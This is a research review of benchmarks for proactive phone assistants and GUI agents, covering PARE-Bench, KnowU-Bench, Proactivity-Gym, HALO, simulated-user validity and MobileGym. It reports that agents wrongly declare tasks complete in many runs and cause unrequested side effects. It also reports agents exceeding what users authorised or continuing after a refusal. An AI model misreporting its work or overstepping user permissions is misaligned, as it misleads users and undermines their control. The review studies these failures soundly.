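The acceptance rates here are lower than in the main results because some users accepted an offer only after looking around. Adding those later acceptances brings the rate to within about 1.5 percentage points of the main result for six of the seven models, all except Gemma.

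GPT-5 made many offers, but the user rejected no larger a share of them than of Claude's. GPT-5 differs from Claude mostly in the last column, so its offers were more often too early than wrong. The two Gemini models have the opposite weakness. The user looked for more information after their offers about as often as after Claude's, but rejected them almost twice as often.

Gemma has the lowest rejection rate, but this is clearly not a good sign, because the user ignored most of its offers and rarely accepted them later. Under PARE's formal rewards, almost none of these offers would have reduced Gemma's reward.

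### Failing tools and junk notifications

Nathani and colleagues also tested the assistants under worse conditions. In one experiment, they made each tool call fail at random with a probability of 10%, 20% or 40%. The assistants still made offers at the same rate, and the user accepted as many of them. Claude's success rate stayed between 40% and 45% even when 40% of calls failed, presumably because it tried again. Qwen's also held steady at 18% to 20%, while Llama's fell from 20% to 8%.

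Llama's 20% is twice its score in the main results, so these runs probably used a smaller set of scenarios. They are useful for comparing each model's scores at different failure rates, but not for comparing those scores with the main results.

In the other experiment, junk notifications such as promotional emails arrived at random, averaging two, four or six per minute. Claude and Qwen were again stable. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama got worse as notifications became more frequent, and Gemma's success rate stayed near zero throughout. Model size doesn't predict robustness well, since a four-billion-parameter model was more robust to distractions than GPT-5, though it succeeded much less often.

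The junk had little effect on how often the assistants made offers or how often the user accepted them. If the assistants had mistaken advertisements for real tasks, the user should have rejected more offers. The damage may instead occur while the assistants carry out tasks, or come from offers that the user accepts but that miss the scenario's goal.

### Compared with a single-call test

Tests like the original Berkeley leaderboard give the model a request and check one function call. In PARE-Bench, the model receives no request and must also interact with a person.

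| Ability | Single-call test | PARE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring the goal | Not tested, because the request states it | Tested through emails, messages and the user's actions |
| Finding information | Not tested, because the request contains it | Needed, since the assistant has to search the apps |
| Timing | Not tested | Tested, since the assistant can offer help too early or too late |
| Getting consent | Not tested, because the request implies it | Needed before the assistant can change any data |
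| Choosing functions and arguments | Tested directly | Needed after consent, but scored only through the final result |
| Consistency | Usually not tested | Four runs of every scenario |
| Navigating screens | Not tested | Done by the simulated user, not the assistant |
| Recognising buttons and layouts | Not tested | Not tested |

PARE-Bench is broader than a single-call test, but its failures are harder to explain. If a model gives the wrong date in a single-call test, the error is visible in the call. If it fails to put a meeting in PARE's calendar, it may have entered the wrong date, the user may have rejected its offer, or it may never have noticed the email. Developers need the run's log to find out which.

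The scores can narrow down why an assistant fails. A low acceptance rate with many rejections suggests that the assistant misread the goal, and many "gather context" responses suggest bad timing. When the user accepts most offers but few goals are achieved, the assistant probably has trouble carrying them out. A test of single function calls can then help check whether it can call functions well enough in the first place.

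### Other tests of proactive help

Several research groups published tests of proactive assistants in 2026. In *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the assistant operates an emulated Android phone through its screens. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) introduces Proactivity-Gym, which follows an assistant over several simulated days. In HALO, people judge the assistant's responses.

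| Benchmark | How the assistant acts | Length of a test | Who decides whether help is welcome | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARE-Bench | API calls | Up to 10 turns | A language model playing the user | Goal achieved in 42% of runs (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| KnowU-Bench | Taps and typing | One task | A language model with a hidden user profile | 69% of proactive tasks (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| Proactivity-Gym | Tool calls | 7 to 10 simulated days | Fixed rules, with a language model writing the reply | 65 out of 100 for task capability (Claude Opus 5) |
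| HALO | App commands | One response | Human annotators | 73% of responses acceptable (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

The percentages in the last column measure different things, so a higher one doesn't mean that a benchmark is easier or that its best model is better.

#### KnowU-Bench: knowing when to do nothing

KnowU-Bench has 42 general tasks with clear instructions, 86 personalised tasks with vague ones, such as to order lunch, and 64 proactive tasks with no instructions. The simulated user has a profile of habits and preferences, but the assistant sees only a log of what the user did on the phone.

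In a proactive task, the assistant learns the time, the user's location and what is on the screen. For example, if the user has just arrived at the office in the morning, the assistant should order coffee, ask first or do nothing, depending on the user's habits. The same situation comes up for a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother, and the right answer can differ between them.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 60% of all tasks, the best overall result. On proactive tasks, it passed 84% of the easy ones and 53% of the hard ones. Chen and colleagues examined its 20 proactive failures. In 12 it acted when it should not have, and in 4 it did nothing when it should have acted. Only 3 came from trouble with the screens, and in 1 it continued after the user had said no. These are small numbers from a single model, but they suggest that giving the assistant direct API access, as PARE does,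 would have prevented few of the failures.

Chen and colleagues' summary that even frontier models fall below 50% on vague instructions is consistent with Claude's 44% on personalised tasks, but not with Claude's proactive results.

KnowU-Bench also gives credit for correctly staying silent. PARE-Bench doesn't, because each of its scenarios has a task to complete. This makes PARE-Bench a weaker test of restraint, but it prevents passive assistants from scoring well. In KnowU-Bench, Qwen3.5-397B passed about 63% of the proactive tasks even though it acted in only 32% of the cases where it should have. Chen and colleagues therefore report separate rates for acting, staying silent and stopping after a rejection.

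#### Proactivity-Gym: several days with the same user

PARE's runs are too short to show whether an annoying offer makes the user less willing to accept the next one. Proactivity-Gym has ten scenarios, each lasting seven to ten simulated days, with 124 possible tasks in total. Each scenario comes with three users, called Reviewer, Planner and Operator, who want different amounts of control.

In one scenario, Jordan asks whether a monitor really costs £150. The assistant should notice that Jordan also needs a £10 cable to connect it to the laptop. Operator has approved the £160 purchase, so the assistant may go ahead. Planner lets the assistant save a plan but wants to approve the purchase, and Reviewer wants to approve both saving the plan and making the purchase.

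Fixed rules decide whether the simulated user approves a request, and a language model only writes the reply. This design is stricter than PARE's, in which the language model makes the decision. Using fixed rules makes approvals easier to reproduce, but the simulated user can only respond in ways the designers foresaw.

Oh and colleagues tested 23 combinations of a model and a harness and scored three things separately:

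- Task capability is the quality of the assistant's work, including whether it noticed needs the user had not mentioned.
- Temporal allocation is whether it does the urgent task now and explicitly postpones the one that can wait.
- Trust includes whether it goes as far as the user wants, for example by making a suggestion instead of a purchase.

Claude Opus 5 had the best average on all three measures. It scored 65.1 out of 100 for task capability, handled timing correctly in 51.7% of runs, and matched the user's wishes about control in 52.4% of tasks. Every other model averaged below 20% on timing. The main experiments ran without extended reasoning. When Oh and colleagues set GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning to the highest level, its task capability rose from 50 to 59 and its timing score from 10% to 17%, but its trust scores barely changed.

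An assistant gets no credit for timing if it does the urgent task but never mentions the other one. Across all combinations, assistants chose the right urgent task in 44% of runs but explicitly postponed the other in only 11%. The harness also made a large difference, with Opus 5 scoring 62% on timing in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, and 41% in Anthropic's Claude Code.

Oh and colleagues also asked 30 people to judge written examples. They accepted correct help only 27% of the time when it competed with the user's current work. They accepted help 98% of the time when the assistant had prepared it overnight, even though it needed corrections in the morning. This supports PARE's premise that timing matters, but it also suggests that an assistant could do the work quietly and present it later, an option PARE doesn't have.

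The participants also rated their trust in assistants over a simulated week. When an assistant stopped respecting the user's wishes, trust fell by an average of 1.9 points on a five-point scale, even though the assistant's work was correct. Trust rose by only 1.3 points when an assistant began respecting those wishes again. In PARE-Bench, a rejected offer lowers the acceptance rate, but the user does not remember the rejection in the next run.

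#### HALO: people as judges

HALO replays a series of events up to a certain moment, and the assistant then gives a single response, which can be to do nothing. Twenty annotators judged whether each of 8,000 responses from ten models was acceptable and, if not, whether it was too early, too late, too little or too much.

On HALO, Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest share of acceptable responses at 72.9%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 69.8%. GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest at 30.4%. These figures aren't directly comparable to PARE's similar acceptance rates, which cover only offers, because HALO also counts correct silence as acceptable.

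Of the rejected responses, 61% came too early, went too far, or both. Intervening more often could also make a model's results worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened far more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash at 623 moments that both models faced, and its share of acceptable responses was 15 percentage points lower. Most of that gap came from moments when the right response was to do nothing.

In one scenario, the user authorised a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent exactly that, and the annotator accepted it. Claude Opus 5.5 read the same restriction but added a name, a location and a request for Saturday morning, so the annotator marked its message as excessive.

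HALO's main weakness is that no user accepts or rejects a response, and earlier mistakes don't affect later moments. Also, only one annotator judged each response, although people differ in how much initiative they like. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators had broadly similar backgrounds.

#### Too much initiative, or too little?

KnowU-Bench and HALO both suggest that assistants mainly do too much, but Proactivity-Gym found that they can also do too little. When the user had given permission to carry out a task, the assistants made no valid attempt in 77% of cases. Even Claude Opus 5 made none in 46%.

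These findings are compatible because the assistants may be bad at adjusting to what a particular user has allowed, rather than too eager or too cautious in general. PARE-Bench can reveal only part of this problem because its assistant must ask before every task. The assistant can't act without permission, and the user can't give it standing permission that it then fails to use.

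## Whether the simulated user is a sound measuring instrument

PARE scores assistants using a simulated user, played by GPT-5-mini in the main results. The simulated user chooses which screens to open and which offers to accept, so using a different model could change the assistants' scores. When Nathani and colleagues tried other models as the user, the strong assistants stayed well ahead of a weak one, but the scores and the order of the leading assistants changed a great deal.

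### Changing the model that plays the user

The test used 50 scenarios, four runs of each, and three models as the user: GPT-5-mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Qwen 3 4B. The table shows the percentage of each assistant's runs that achieved the goal and the percentage of its offers that the user accepted.

| Assistant | Success, GPT-5-mini as user | Success, Claude as user | Success, Qwen as user | Acceptance, GPT-5-mini as user | Acceptance, Claude as user | Acceptance, Qwen as user |
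|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 45.5 | 26.0 | 36.5 | 79.8 | 49.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-5 | 37.0 | 25.0 | 36.5 | 70.7 | 34.7 | 77.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0 | 26.0 | 44.5 | 68.0 | 32.9 | 74.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 20.0 | 13.5 | 11.5 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 76.4 |

When Claude replaced GPT-5-mini as the simulated user, the acceptance rate for the Claude agent's offers fell from 79.8% to 49.5%, and the agent's success rate fell from 45.5% to 26.0%. A PARE score therefore means little unless it is reported with the user model.

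Nathani and colleagues' table only partly supports their conclusion that the assistants rank in the same order with all three simulated users. Qwen always has the lowest success rate, and Claude always has the highest acceptance rate. But Claude's success rate is 10.5 points above Gemini's when GPT-5-mini plays the user, equal to it when Claude does, and 8 points below it when Qwen does. This 18.5-point swing is about four times its standard error, so chance differences between runs probably don't explain it.

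There are two smaller exceptions when Qwen simulates the user. It accepts the Qwen agent's offers slightly more often than Gemini's, though the difference is within the margin of error. The Qwen agent also makes fewer offers than Claude, although the paper says Claude consistently makes the fewest.

The choice of scenarios also affects how the models compare. With GPT-5-mini as the user, Claude and Gemini were level on the full benchmark, but Claude is clearly ahead on these 50 scenarios.

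The paper also reports that models don't favour their own offers, on the grounds that Claude's offers have the highest acceptance rate with every simulated user. This is a weak test, because a Claude user could favour Claude's offers even if they were also the best. When Claude replaced GPT-5-mini as the simulated user, acceptance fell by 30 points for Claude's own offers and by 35 to 38 points for the others. When Qwen replaced GPT-5-mini, acceptance rose by 15 points for Qwen's own offers and by at most 7 points for the others.

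Favouritism would produce both patterns, but there are other explanations. Claude may be better at telling good offers from bad ones, and Qwen's offers started with the lowest acceptance rate, so they had the most room to improve. A better test would show all three user models the same offers at the same moments. In any case, neither model gained an advantage in success from having itself as the user.

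Some of the difference between users may come from the prompt, which tells the user twice to be "EXTREMELY STRICT" and to reject an offer when unsure. Claude may follow these instructions more literally than Qwen. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, cite earlier research in which handwritten instructions about behaviour made simulated users exaggerate that behaviour, to a degree that varied by model. Running the three users again with milder wording would show whether this happens in PARE.

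Nathani and colleagues prefer GPT-5-mini because it falls between the other two in strictness and separates the assistants on both measures. These properties are useful for comparing assistants, but they aren't evidence that GPT-5-mini accepts the offers a person would accept.

### Ten turns of one action each

The simulated user soon uses up its ten turns, because opening an app, opening an email and accepting an offer each take one. It also acts first in each turn, so it can't answer an offer made in the tenth.

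The limit particularly affects early offers. Suppose an email arrives while the phone shows the home screen, and the assistant immediately proposes something based on it. A user who wants to read the email before accepting needs one turn to open the app, another to open the email and a third to accept. When users responded to an offer by gathering more context, the run ended before they answered in 62% to 80% of cases, depending on the assistant.

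Combining this with the first responses reported earlier gives the share of all offers that never got an answer:

unanswered = cut off immediately + (gather context × cut off while gathering)

For Claude, this is 2.3% + (17.8% × 65.6%), or about 14%. The same calculation for the other assistants gives the following percentages:

| Assistant | Unanswered | Accepted, of all offers | Accepted, of answered offers |
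|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 14 | 77 | 90 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16 | 70 | 83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 | 66 | 80 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 20 | 63 | 79 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 70 | 89 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 58 | 76 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62 | 24 | 62 |

Gemma's 24% doesn't match the 18% in the main results, so its row is less reliable than the others.

PARE's acceptance rate is the share of all offers that the simulated user accepts, so an unanswered offer lowers it as much as a rejected one. Unanswered offers explain most of the gap between Claude and GPT-5. Among offers that got an answer, the user accepted 90% of Claude's and 89% of GPT-5's.

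The user might have accepted the unanswered offers less often than the answered ones, because it may have been ignoring some of them for good reason. If the user had answered all of them, Claude's acceptance rate could have been anywhere from 77% to 91%, and GPT-5's from 70% to 92%. These ranges are too wide to show which assistant's offers are more acceptable.

The limit also makes early offers look worse than they might be in practice. When the simulated user gathered context and still had time to answer, it accepted 87% of GPT-5's offers. A real phone owner could read the email and return to the offer a minute later, so an offer that came slightly too soon might do little harm, but in PARE the run has usually ended by then.

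A longer turn limit could raise success rates by giving the simulated user time to accept more of the assistant's offers, which would reflect the assistant's work, but also by giving it time to finish more tasks alone. Adding lunch with Jane to the calendar takes the user nine actions, so with 20 turns it could often finish that task even if the assistant were useless.

Nathani and colleagues suggest studying higher limits. Such a study should include an assistant that always stays silent, to show how much of any improvement comes from the user alone. The limit could also vary by scenario, so that scenarios in apps with many screens are not at a disadvantage. Each scenario comes with a scripted solution, so researchers could allow, for example, twice as many turns as its user needs.

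### The missing comparison with a flat-API user

All three user models in the test above stepped through the same screens. Nathani and colleagues never gave them a flat API for comparison, so the results can't show what effect the screens have.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, propose that if a study's conclusions depend heavily on simulated people, the researchers should either justify the simulation with evidence from real people or report how the results change with a different simulation. Nathani and colleagues did the second for the model that plays the user, but not for its interface.

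Simply replacing the screens with a flat API would change two things at once. The user would work faster, and the assistant would see fewer steps. To separate these effects, an experiment needs three versions of the user:

- The screen user works as in PARE.
- The flat user can call any app function at any time. It still gets shortened notifications and needs a call to read a whole email.
- The delayed user has the same functions as the flat user, but each call takes as many turns as the route through the screens would. The assistant sees only the completed call, and the user can answer offers while waiting.

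Comparing the flat and delayed users would show the effect of working more slowly. Comparing the delayed and screen users would mainly show how much the assistant learns from individual steps, such as the user opening Calendar straight after reading Jane's email.

Each version also needs runs with a silent assistant, because a flat user can complete many tasks without help. The quantity to compare is:

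assistant's contribution = success with the assistant − success with a silent assistant

In a hypothetical example, a screen user reaches the goal in 42% of runs with an assistant and 5% without one, while a flat user reaches it in 80% with the assistant and 75% without. The flat user succeeds more often, but the assistant adds only 5 percentage points to its success rate, compared with 37 for the screen user.

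All versions should use the same scenarios, user model and assistants. With four assistants plus a silent one, 143 scenarios and four runs of each, the experiment would take 8,580 runs, about twice as many as PARE's main results. Repeating part of it with a second user model would show whether the effect of the screens depends on the user model.

Simulating the individual steps would be worthwhile if the assistant contributed much more with the screen user than with the delayed user. If the contributions were about the same, a timer could replace most of the work of building state machines. The screens could also change which assistant ranks first, for instance by favouring one that interprets navigation well. The results would apply only to simulated users, because people might navigate quite differently.

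### How simulated users compare with people

The largest comparison of human and simulated users comes from customer service. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. They then ran the same tasks with 31 simulated customers, again using GPT-5.2 as the agent.

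The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations when people played the customer. It succeeded more often when most general-purpose models played that role, with success reaching 77.8% for some of them. The simulated customers gave more information at the start and were less likely to complain when something went wrong. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%.

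Zhou and colleagues combined measures of communication style, information sharing, clarification, reactions to errors, task outcomes and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably better simulators.

Phan and colleagues report a larger gap for a newer agent, GPT-5.5. It succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when the customer was one of three frontier models, and 63.6% of the time when the customer was a person. Zhou and colleagues report the same 63.6% with human customers, but their agent was GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, some of the gap comes from the stronger agent rather than easier customers.

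Simulated users can make a test harder or easier. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared people in four countries with a simulated user on 18 retail tasks from τ-bench. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with the simulated user but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On one group of moderately difficult tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated user and 39.0% with people.

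Part of the first difference probably comes from how the hardest tasks were selected. They were the ones the agent had failed five times out of five with the simulated user, and some of these failures must have been bad luck. Bad luck can't explain the second difference, which goes the other way. Subtracting a fixed number of points from a simulated score therefore won't give a good estimate of the score with real users.

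People also differ from one another. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% for those who spoke African American Vernacular English. PARE uses one set of instructions for all its users, and Nathani and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't model differences in personality or trust, though some owners would accept almost any offer and others would reject a good one that interrupted them.

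Simulated users can still be good enough for comparing assistants. *SimulatorArena* (2025) used 909 conversations in which people worked with language models on maths tutoring or document writing. Simulators that had a profile of a person's background and message style gave ratings that had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with human ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, so 0.7 is a fairly strong match, but assistants of similar quality could still be ranked in the wrong order.

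These studies are about conversations, whereas PARE's simulated user mainly navigates apps and accepts or rejects offers. Excessive politeness matters less in PARE, but patience and willingness to accept help matter a lot. Google Research's *ConvApparel* lists unusual patience among the faults of simulated users. PARE tells its user to be strict, which might correct for this or go too far, so it isn't clear whether the acceptance rates are too high or too low.

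### People take longer routes through apps

Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh (2025), in *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough*, provide evidence closer to PARE. They gave ten people and two language models the same tasks in a language-learning app and a travel-booking app. Both groups worked from the same screens and could move between those screens in the same ways.

People completed 88.2% of the tasks, while GPT-4 completed all of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 97.2%. In completed tasks, people took an average of 10.4 steps and the models about 7.5. People's routes also differed more from the best ones. When unsure, they often tried several menus to see what was there. Some misremembered where they had seen a feature and went to the wrong screen.

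The prompt probably made the models more efficient by having them consider and rate every plausible next step. They also had a complete record of what they had already seen. PARE's prompt similarly encourages efficiency by instructing the simulated user to act "naturally and efficiently as a real user would".

PARE's user may therefore be too direct. If people needed as many extra steps in PARE as they did in this study, the nine actions for Jane's lunch would become about twelve, more than a run allows. The assistant would also encounter more false clues, such as an owner opening Notes by mistake on the way to Calendar. Assistants that seem good at interpreting tidy sequences might handle these badly.

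Zhong and colleagues also found a possible remedy. When they asked the models to point out confusing screens during the task, the screens GPT-4 chose were often ones that people also found confusing. A simulated user could use such predictions to hesitate or take a wrong turn in plausible places. This would need testing against recordings of people, because mistakes in the wrong places would make the simulation worse.

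Even a plausible sequence of steps may not be what a particular person would do. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used 31,865 real Amazon shopping sessions. They showed each model the current page and everything the customer had done so far, then asked it to predict the next action. DeepSeek-R1, the best model without special training, was right 11.86% of the time. A small model trained on such sessions reached 17.26%.

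This is a hard standard, because a shopping page has many links and several could be reasonable choices. The models are also old. To be useful, a simulated user should make the same kinds of choices about as often as people do, but it doesn't have to reproduce one person's every click. Nathani and colleagues don't report how often PARE's simulated user and real people make the same kinds of choices.

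A model would probably predict more actions correctly on PARE's screens because they offer far fewer choices. On the Contacts app's Edit screen, for example, the only app actions are to view the contact or update it. A random guess would be right half the time, so a higher score there wouldn't mean that the model understood people any better.

### Following the rules and resembling people

Researchers often call a simulator "faithful" when it follows its instructions, which is different from behaving like a person. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that mainly improves how well the simulator follows instructions. The system keeps the simulated user's goals in an agenda outside the conversation. Before each reply, the model can add a task to the top of the agenda, remove a finished task, change a task or leave the agenda as it is. It then writes the reply using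 the updated agenda.

Some simulators keep an agenda, an ordered list of what the simulated user still has to do. Suppose a customer wants to return a lamp and then change a delivery address. If the agent asks for an order number, the simulator puts that question at the top of the list, above the return. After answering, it removes the question and goes back to the lamp, with the address change still on the list. A simulator without an agenda may leave out the address change or end the conversation too soon.

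Zheng and colleagues scored simulators on whether they stayed consistent with the facts, followed the rules, pursued the goal and used the right format. In the retail tasks of τ³-Bench, the agenda raised the score of a large Qwen3 model from 73.1 to 91.3 and that of the smallest Qwen3 model from 50.3 to 72.5. The smallest model gained nothing on another benchmark, MultiWOZ. Zheng and colleagues say this is because small models often make mistakes when they update the agenda.

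A language model judged whether the simulator met these criteria, and the main score did not compare the simulated user with recordings of people. A simulated customer who never forgets anything or changes their mind could get a perfect score. The agenda makes a simulator more dependable but might also make it less like some of the people it represents.

Another approach is to check what the simulated user writes. In *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026), a simulated user discusses a programming problem with an agent but can't run code. The model playing the user reviews each reply before sending it, and rewrites it if, for example, the user claims to have run a test. This can catch many kinds of mistake, but the model may miss errors in its own writing. PARE's screens are more reliable for the narrower job of preventing impossible actions.

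Strict limits can make a simulator seem less human if they also dictate its choices. In *UXSim* (2026), ten graduate students rated a rule-based search simulator 1.9 out of 5 for resemblance to a human, and a more flexible one that used a language model 4.1. But the flexible simulator's logs included its written thoughts, which may have made it seem more human regardless of its actions. PARE avoids some of this rigidity because its fixed rules determine only what is possible, and a language model chooses among the options.

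Restricting the simulated user's actions makes PARE more realistic in one respect, because the user must open a contact before editing it. It also makes runs more consistent, because every user faces the same choices on the same screen. But it doesn't make those choices more human, or even similar across models. In Nathani and colleagues' test, which gave each simulated user identical screens, Claude accepted 49.5% of the Claude assistant's offers and Qwen accepted 80.0%.

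Training simulated users on human behaviour may help more with their choices. Phan and colleagues trained small models on human conversations and on 13 behaviours found in them, such as changing requirements and refusing to clarify. Purpose-built simulators, including theirs, brought the agent's success rate to within 10.3 points of the human figure, while every model not trained to simulate users was at least 14.9 points away. The doubt about where the human figure came from applies here too. These simulators learned to converse, so PARE's simulated user would need similar data on how people move through apps and respond to offers.

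Describing human habits in a prompt takes less effort but can make the simulated user worse. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on the differences they had found. It made GPT-5-mini more like people in some ways, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a sample of 50 tasks. GPT-5-mini is also the default user in PARE, so adding a few lines about impatience to its prompt may not be enough.

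Researchers could check PARE against people without having them repeat all 143 scenarios. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks that covers each domain. People would have to use the simulated phone while an assistant made offers, because recordings alone can't show how someone would have answered an offer they never received.

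For *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues collected conversations with both a good and a deliberately bad shopping assistant, to test whether simulators react to the difference as people do. PARE could usefully add a similar comparison by having participants work with Claude in some scenarios and Gemma in others. In the main results, GPT-5-mini accepted 78% of Claude's offers and 18% of Gemma's. If people accepted, for example, 60% and 40%, PARE would rank the two models correctly but greatly exaggerate the difference.

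## Simulated phones that the tested agent must navigate itself

In AndroidWorld, MobileGym and several newer environments, the agent being scored has to navigate the apps itself, usually from screenshots, whereas the assistant that PARE scores never opens a screen. These environments therefore also test navigation and visual grounding, and researchers need apps that look and behave like real ones.

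### Knowing where to go and where to tap

Navigation is knowing which screen to open next, and visual grounding is finding the right spot on the current one. To change Jane's phone number, an agent must know that the Edit screen comes after her Detail screen, then recognise the edit button, perhaps a small pencil icon, and tap inside it.

PARE's assistant needs neither skill, and its simulated user needs only the first, because it picks from a list of named actions and doesn't have to tap the right spot on a screen.

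Wu and colleagues describe a run on a real phone in which a small model had to publish a Reddit post in a community that requires a tag. The model located the Post button but did not identify the missing tag as the reason it was greyed out, and tapped the same point until its 60 steps ran out. After extra training, the model tapped the button twice, detected an asterisk next to the tag field, added a tag and published the post in 22 steps.

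Agents can also know what to do and fail to do it. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleWoB*, a benchmark of apps written by coding agents, picked out 11 tasks that involve sliders, date pickers, dragging or long presses. People completed all 11. Gemini 3 Pro completed five, and the other four agents each averaged between 0.5 and 1.5. The agents sometimes tapped or dragged imprecisely, and sometimes didn't know how a control worked, such as whether a scrollbar responds to taps.

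Many agents get help with grounding. Android provides an accessibility tree, a structured list of the elements on the screen, for tools such as screen readers. An agent can choose an element from this list and let software tap it. *Coati* (Ying, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the tree together with screenshots. *AppSim-Bench* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead marks the elements in the screenshots it gives to Claude, GPT and Gemini, so these models can pick a mark without working out coordinates. MobileGym and ScaleWoB provide plain screenshots, so their scores depend more on visual grounding.

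### Emulators, real phones and simulators

An emulator runs the actual Android system on a computer. Researchers can install apps on it, save a snapshot and restore it before each run. But many commercial apps block emulators, and AndroidWorld uses only system apps and simple open-source ones.

Real phones can run everyday apps, but the live accounts are hard to reset. MobileBench-OL, for example, has 1,080 tasks in 80 Chinese-language apps on physical phones. Its verifier checks for particular elements on the screen, and Wu and colleagues note that an unexpected pop-up or a minor update can break these checks.

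A purpose-built simulator contains imitations of everyday apps, so researchers control all the data.

| | Emulator | Real phone | Purpose-built simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | AndroidWorld | MobileBench-OL | MobileGym |
| Apps | System and open-source apps | Commercial apps | Imitations of commercial apps, plus system apps |
| Returning to the start | Restore a snapshot | Often impossible | Reload the stored state |
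| How the verifier checks a task | Reads the apps' data | Looks for elements on the screen | Reads the stored state |
| Memory for each copy | About 4.5 GB | Each copy needs another phone | About 0.4 GB |

AppSim-Bench combines the first and third approaches by running imitation apps on actual Android.

### AndroidWorld and MobileWorld

AndroidWorld's 116 tasks are templates. In a messaging task, for instance, the recipient and text can change from run to run, so an agent can't rely on a memorised sequence of taps.

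In 2024, the best agent that Rawles and colleagues tested completed 30.6% of the tasks, while people completed about 80%. In November 2026, Ying and colleagues reported that Coati, an agent that users install as an app, averaged 86.5% over three trials with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Agents that work mainly through commands or code scored 71.8% in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) and 81.9% in *StateAct*.

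Scores for a single agent can also depend on who runs the test. In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran the agent FinalRun with Gemini 3.0 Flash, and it completed 68% of 104 AndroidWorld tasks. Ying and colleagues ran the same agent with the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, and it completed about 59% of all 116 tasks. The 12 extra tasks may explain part of the difference, but a newer model would normally do better, so the way each team set up the agent and the phone probably matters too. Comparisons are more reliable when one team runs every agent. In Ying and colleagues' comparison, the second-best agent, Artemis, completed 77.6% of the tasks.

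MobileWorld is a harder emulator benchmark with 201 tasks in 20 apps. It replaces commercial apps with substitutes whose databases the verifier can query directly. Many tasks are long and involve several apps. Some tasks require the agent to ask the user for information, and some let it call external tools, so researchers often report a separate score for the tasks that need only the screen.

On those screen-only tasks, *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gives a success rate of 82.1% for its 27-billion-parameter model with a limit of 50 steps per run. The rate rose to 85.5% with a limit of 100 steps, so a few of the failed runs just needed more steps.

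### MobileGym: a phone stored as text

Twelve of MobileGym's 28 apps imitate everyday apps such as WeChat, Alipay and Spotify, and the other 16 are system apps such as Contacts and Clock. MobileGym keeps everything the agent can change in JSON, a text format for structured data. The agent can't change public content, such as posts and products, so MobileGym stores it separately. This keeps the changeable data small even though there are more than 190,000 items of public content.

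Researchers can read this JSON, edit it to set up a task, reload an earlier version to reset the phone, and start many phones from the same file. A new copy starts in about 3 seconds, compared with 78 seconds for AndroidWorld. Wu and colleagues ran 256 copies on one server and finished all 256 test tasks in about six minutes.

Exact copies are especially useful for training. Wu and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model attempts the same task eight times and training reinforces the attempts that did better than the rest of the group. The comparison is fair only if all eight attempts start from the same state, which a live app can't guarantee.

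The JSON format also makes it easy for MobileGym's verifier to compare the phone before and after a run. If an agent texts Jane but accidentally turns off an alarm along the way, the comparison looks like this in simplified form:

| Stored item | Before | After | Did the task call for this change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages to Jane | None | "I'll be there" | Yes |
| 7:30 alarm | On | Off | No |

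MobileGym reports the change to the alarm as an unexpected side effect.

Some tasks ask for information, such as the temperature in Beijing. The agent answers by filling in a form in an app called AnswerSheet, where a field may accept only a number or a date. This keeps a correct answer from failing because of its wording. However, an agent that types "34°C" into a number field fails even if the temperature is right, so these tasks also test whether the agent can follow a format.

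### How nine agents did

The MobileGym test set has 256 task templates. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each agent completed the task, wrongly declared it complete, or caused an unexpected side effect.

| Agent | Success | Wrongly declared complete | Unexpected side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.8 | 34.0 | 5.5 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 52.0 | 33.6 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 45.7 | 34.0 | 14.5 |
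| AutoGLM-Phone-9B | 20.0 | 39.6 | 12.6 |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 15.4 | 22.9 | 7.7 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Think | 15.1 | 30.4 | 14.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 13.8 | 38.6 | 11.0 |
| Step-GUI-4B | 12.9 | 37.0 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | 9.4 | 15.9 | 10.0 |

The top three are general-purpose models from large companies. The next five are much smaller models trained specifically to operate screens, and the last is a small general-purpose model.

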